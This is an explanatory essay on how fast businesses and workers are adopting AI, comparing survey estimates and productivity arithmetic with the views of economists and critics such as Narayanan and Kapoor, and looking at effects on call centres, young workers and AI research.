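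The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their recent use of AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share using it rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Older figures are not comparable because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the bureau used to ask only about AI used in producing goods or services. Large companies use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated that an average of 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees used it over six recent surveys.

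Other surveys give much higher adoption rates. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but this is based on customers of Ramp, a payments company. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares it with a McKinsey survey in which over a third of respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

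| Survey | Who it covers | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's US business customers | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

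The Census figure is the best estimate for all US businesses, but it gives a small shop the same weight as a large bank. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. Some staff also use AI without their employer counting it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work.

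Half of US businesses will use AI in about two years if the Census share keeps growing at the same percentage rate, or in about three if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points. Electric motors took ten years to go from 25% to 50% of factory power. AI therefore seems to be spreading three to five times as fast, but the comparison favors AI because a business counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot.

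### Why a billion users can have a small effect

Most people still use AI for only a small part of their work. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite an earlier estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time on those tasks. If AI helps with a share *h* of working hours and saves a share *s* of that time, output per hour rises by

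$$\frac{1}{1-hs}-1$$

This is Amdahl's law again, and it assumes that people put the saved time to equally productive use.

| Share of working hours AI helps with | Time saved on that work | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 3.5% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 430% |

A gain of 0.9% over three years adds about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity. Many people also use chatbots for private purposes, and national accounts largely miss the value of free services.

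Saved time does not always benefit the economy either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competitors in law and scientific research use much of it to try to outdo each other. If both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the court doesn't reach a better or faster decision.

### Call centres and young workers

Call centres should be among the easiest workplaces in which to adopt AI, because agents already work by phone and screen, often from written procedures, and managers measure what they do. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or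 office jobs, usually for less pay.

The drop is larger than 5.3% when measured against the earlier growth trend. But it took almost three years and did not happen in every country. The Philippine industry association says its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times. Some of that growth could be work that moved there from richer countries.

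The clearest sign of AI's effect on jobs across the economy is among young workers. In their August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread displacement, but the AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. They had earlier measured a 16% relative fall in employment for people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs that generative AI affects most, but no such fall for experienced staff. Slower hiring can cause a relative decline without any layoffs, so total employment may barely change at first.

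### The dispute over record-fast adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that companies and people are adopting AI at record speed. They argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight without many of them using it for anything important.

They especially criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, with Spotify, which was at first open only by invitation, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads was then something of a disappointment. In the year after ChatGPT reached 100 million users, it apparently grew only to 200 million.

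That slowdown didn't last. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion less than a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the chart is poor evidence, but ChatGPT kept growing long after curious early adopters had tried it. Their point about depth of use is better supported, since it matches the hours that executives report.

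Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI's spread feels faster than it is. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers and connections to become affordable, and they gained experience in the meantime. New AI abilities reach people instantly, so they constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that removing the wait for access probably made diffusion slightly faster.

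### Remote workers, new firms and AI companies' own use

Proponents of the fast view reply that an AI system able to work like a remote employee would require firms to reorganise much less than electric motors did. It could join meetings, read the same documents as its colleagues and take over an existing job without changes to the role.

The electricity precedent supports this reply in one respect. Replacing the steam engine saved factories little because power was a small part of their costs. Pay, by contrast, accounts for more than half of US national income, so cutting labour costs by a quarter would save over 12% of all costs even if firms didn't reorganise. The equivalent saving on coal was less than 1%.

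Present systems have not achieved this, even in call centres. Radiology is another reason for caution. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show the profession projected to grow for decades, and he knows of no skill that anyone has identified to explain this. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Or perhaps nobody has yet built a system that can do all of a radiologist's tasks, so radiology doesn't refute the claim about a true remote employee.

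New firms can avoid some of the disruption of changing old processes. McElheran and colleagues found that older factories suffered much of the early loss from AI, and that about half of this loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had previously worked. Among younger plants, a standard step up in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more. These findings support the fast view's reasoning, but a 2% difference would not let new firms displace old ones quickly.

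Competition from new firms may matter more for AI than it did for electricity. Old factories wore out, so their owners eventually had to rebuild. David observed that a company's data and procedures do not wear out, so nothing forces it to redesign them at any particular time. A rival built around AI could provide that pressure. A new software company can start within weeks, whereas a new bank or hospital needs a licence and people's trust.

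The third reply, that AI companies can use their systems before anyone else does, has the best evidence. General Electric provides a precedent. Its factory in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large one to give groups of machines their own motors, and by 1892 it had 43 motors driving machinery in about 40 workshops. At Anthropic, METR attributed most of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI, at a time when about a quarter of US businesses used AI at all. But Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, so early use does not guarantee faster progress. The comparison with General Electric is also imperfect in a way that favours the fast view, because motors helped the company make more motors but could not help design better ones.

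### What economists expect

The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. These forecasts describe a world in which AI progress has modest effects. The expected productivity gain is about half a percent a year, close to what the second row of the hours table would give if AI use roughly doubled.

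Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, described by beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain. Narayanan and Kapoor place their own expectations for AI's effect on labour at the more aggressive end of economists' range, so the normal-technology view does not predict small change.

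A month after that survey, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that change could come much faster. They said AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Forbes (2026) later counted close to 1,800 endorsements.

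Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI "may give us only a few years". Brynjolfsson signed the statement even though his J-curve is one of the main explanations for slow gains. The two positions are compatible, since a J-curve describes a delay, not a small final effect. But the statement uses only "may" and "could", so it shows that many economists take rapid change seriously but not how likely they think it is.

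A calculation of working hours helps explain how economists can accept both forecasts. If progress is slow and AI saves a quarter of the time on a fifth of all work, output per hour rises by about 5%. If progress is rapid and AI saves 90% of the time on 90% of the work, output per hour rises to more than five times its original level. These are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that the gain depends mainly on how much of the work AI can take over and how soon companies let it.

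The statement calls for governments and technology leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) objects that it assigns no specific duty to anyone, although executives from the leading AI companies signed it. He also points out that countries exporting office services, such as call centres, could lose jobs while the profits go elsewhere.

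### What slow adoption does to AI research

Slow adoption directly limits AI's effect on the economy, because AI adds to output only where people use it. Slow adoption limits AI research only indirectly, by reducing the revenue, data and experience that AI companies get from customers.

Revenue is the strongest of these links over several years, because companies need it to pay for chips. Suppose slow adoption left a company with the same amount of AI labour but half the computing power it would otherwise have had. With equal weights on labour and compute, the formula implies that research effort would be 29% lower. The loss is 50% if labour cannot replace compute at all, and 27% if it replaces compute easily.

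So far, slow adoption has not kept AI companies' revenue low. The leading companies' revenue was growing about fourfold a year in late 2025, when only about 18% of US firms used AI. This is possible because a few heavy users can pay more than many occasional ones. Investors can also pay for chips in advance, but only while they expect customers to come later. Over a single year, slow adoption has little effect on AI research, because a company can keep using the chips it already has.

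How much AI progress depends on adoption for data varies by field. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and "needs to learn by doing", so the speed of adoption limits the speed of innovation. This is persuasive for medicine or driving, where only real use shows what happens. It is much less persuasive for coding and AI research, where companies can generate tasks and check the answers themselves. More than a billion users already supply plenty of conversations, but these rarely show whether a patient recovered after a chatbot suggested a treatment. More users would not fix that unless hospitals also shared their results.

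Developers find rare errors and learn what customers need from experience of how their systems are used. Outside adoption matters less for improving at AI research, because the companies' own researchers are demanding users and can report a problem the same day. It matters more for other work, because an agent at an AI company works with code, experiments and reports every day but hardly ever encounters a hospital ward or a courtroom. If skill at AI research transfers to other fields as easily as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, the company can do without that outside experience. Otherwise, slow adoption could leave it with systems that are excellent at improving AI but still clumsy at most other jobs.
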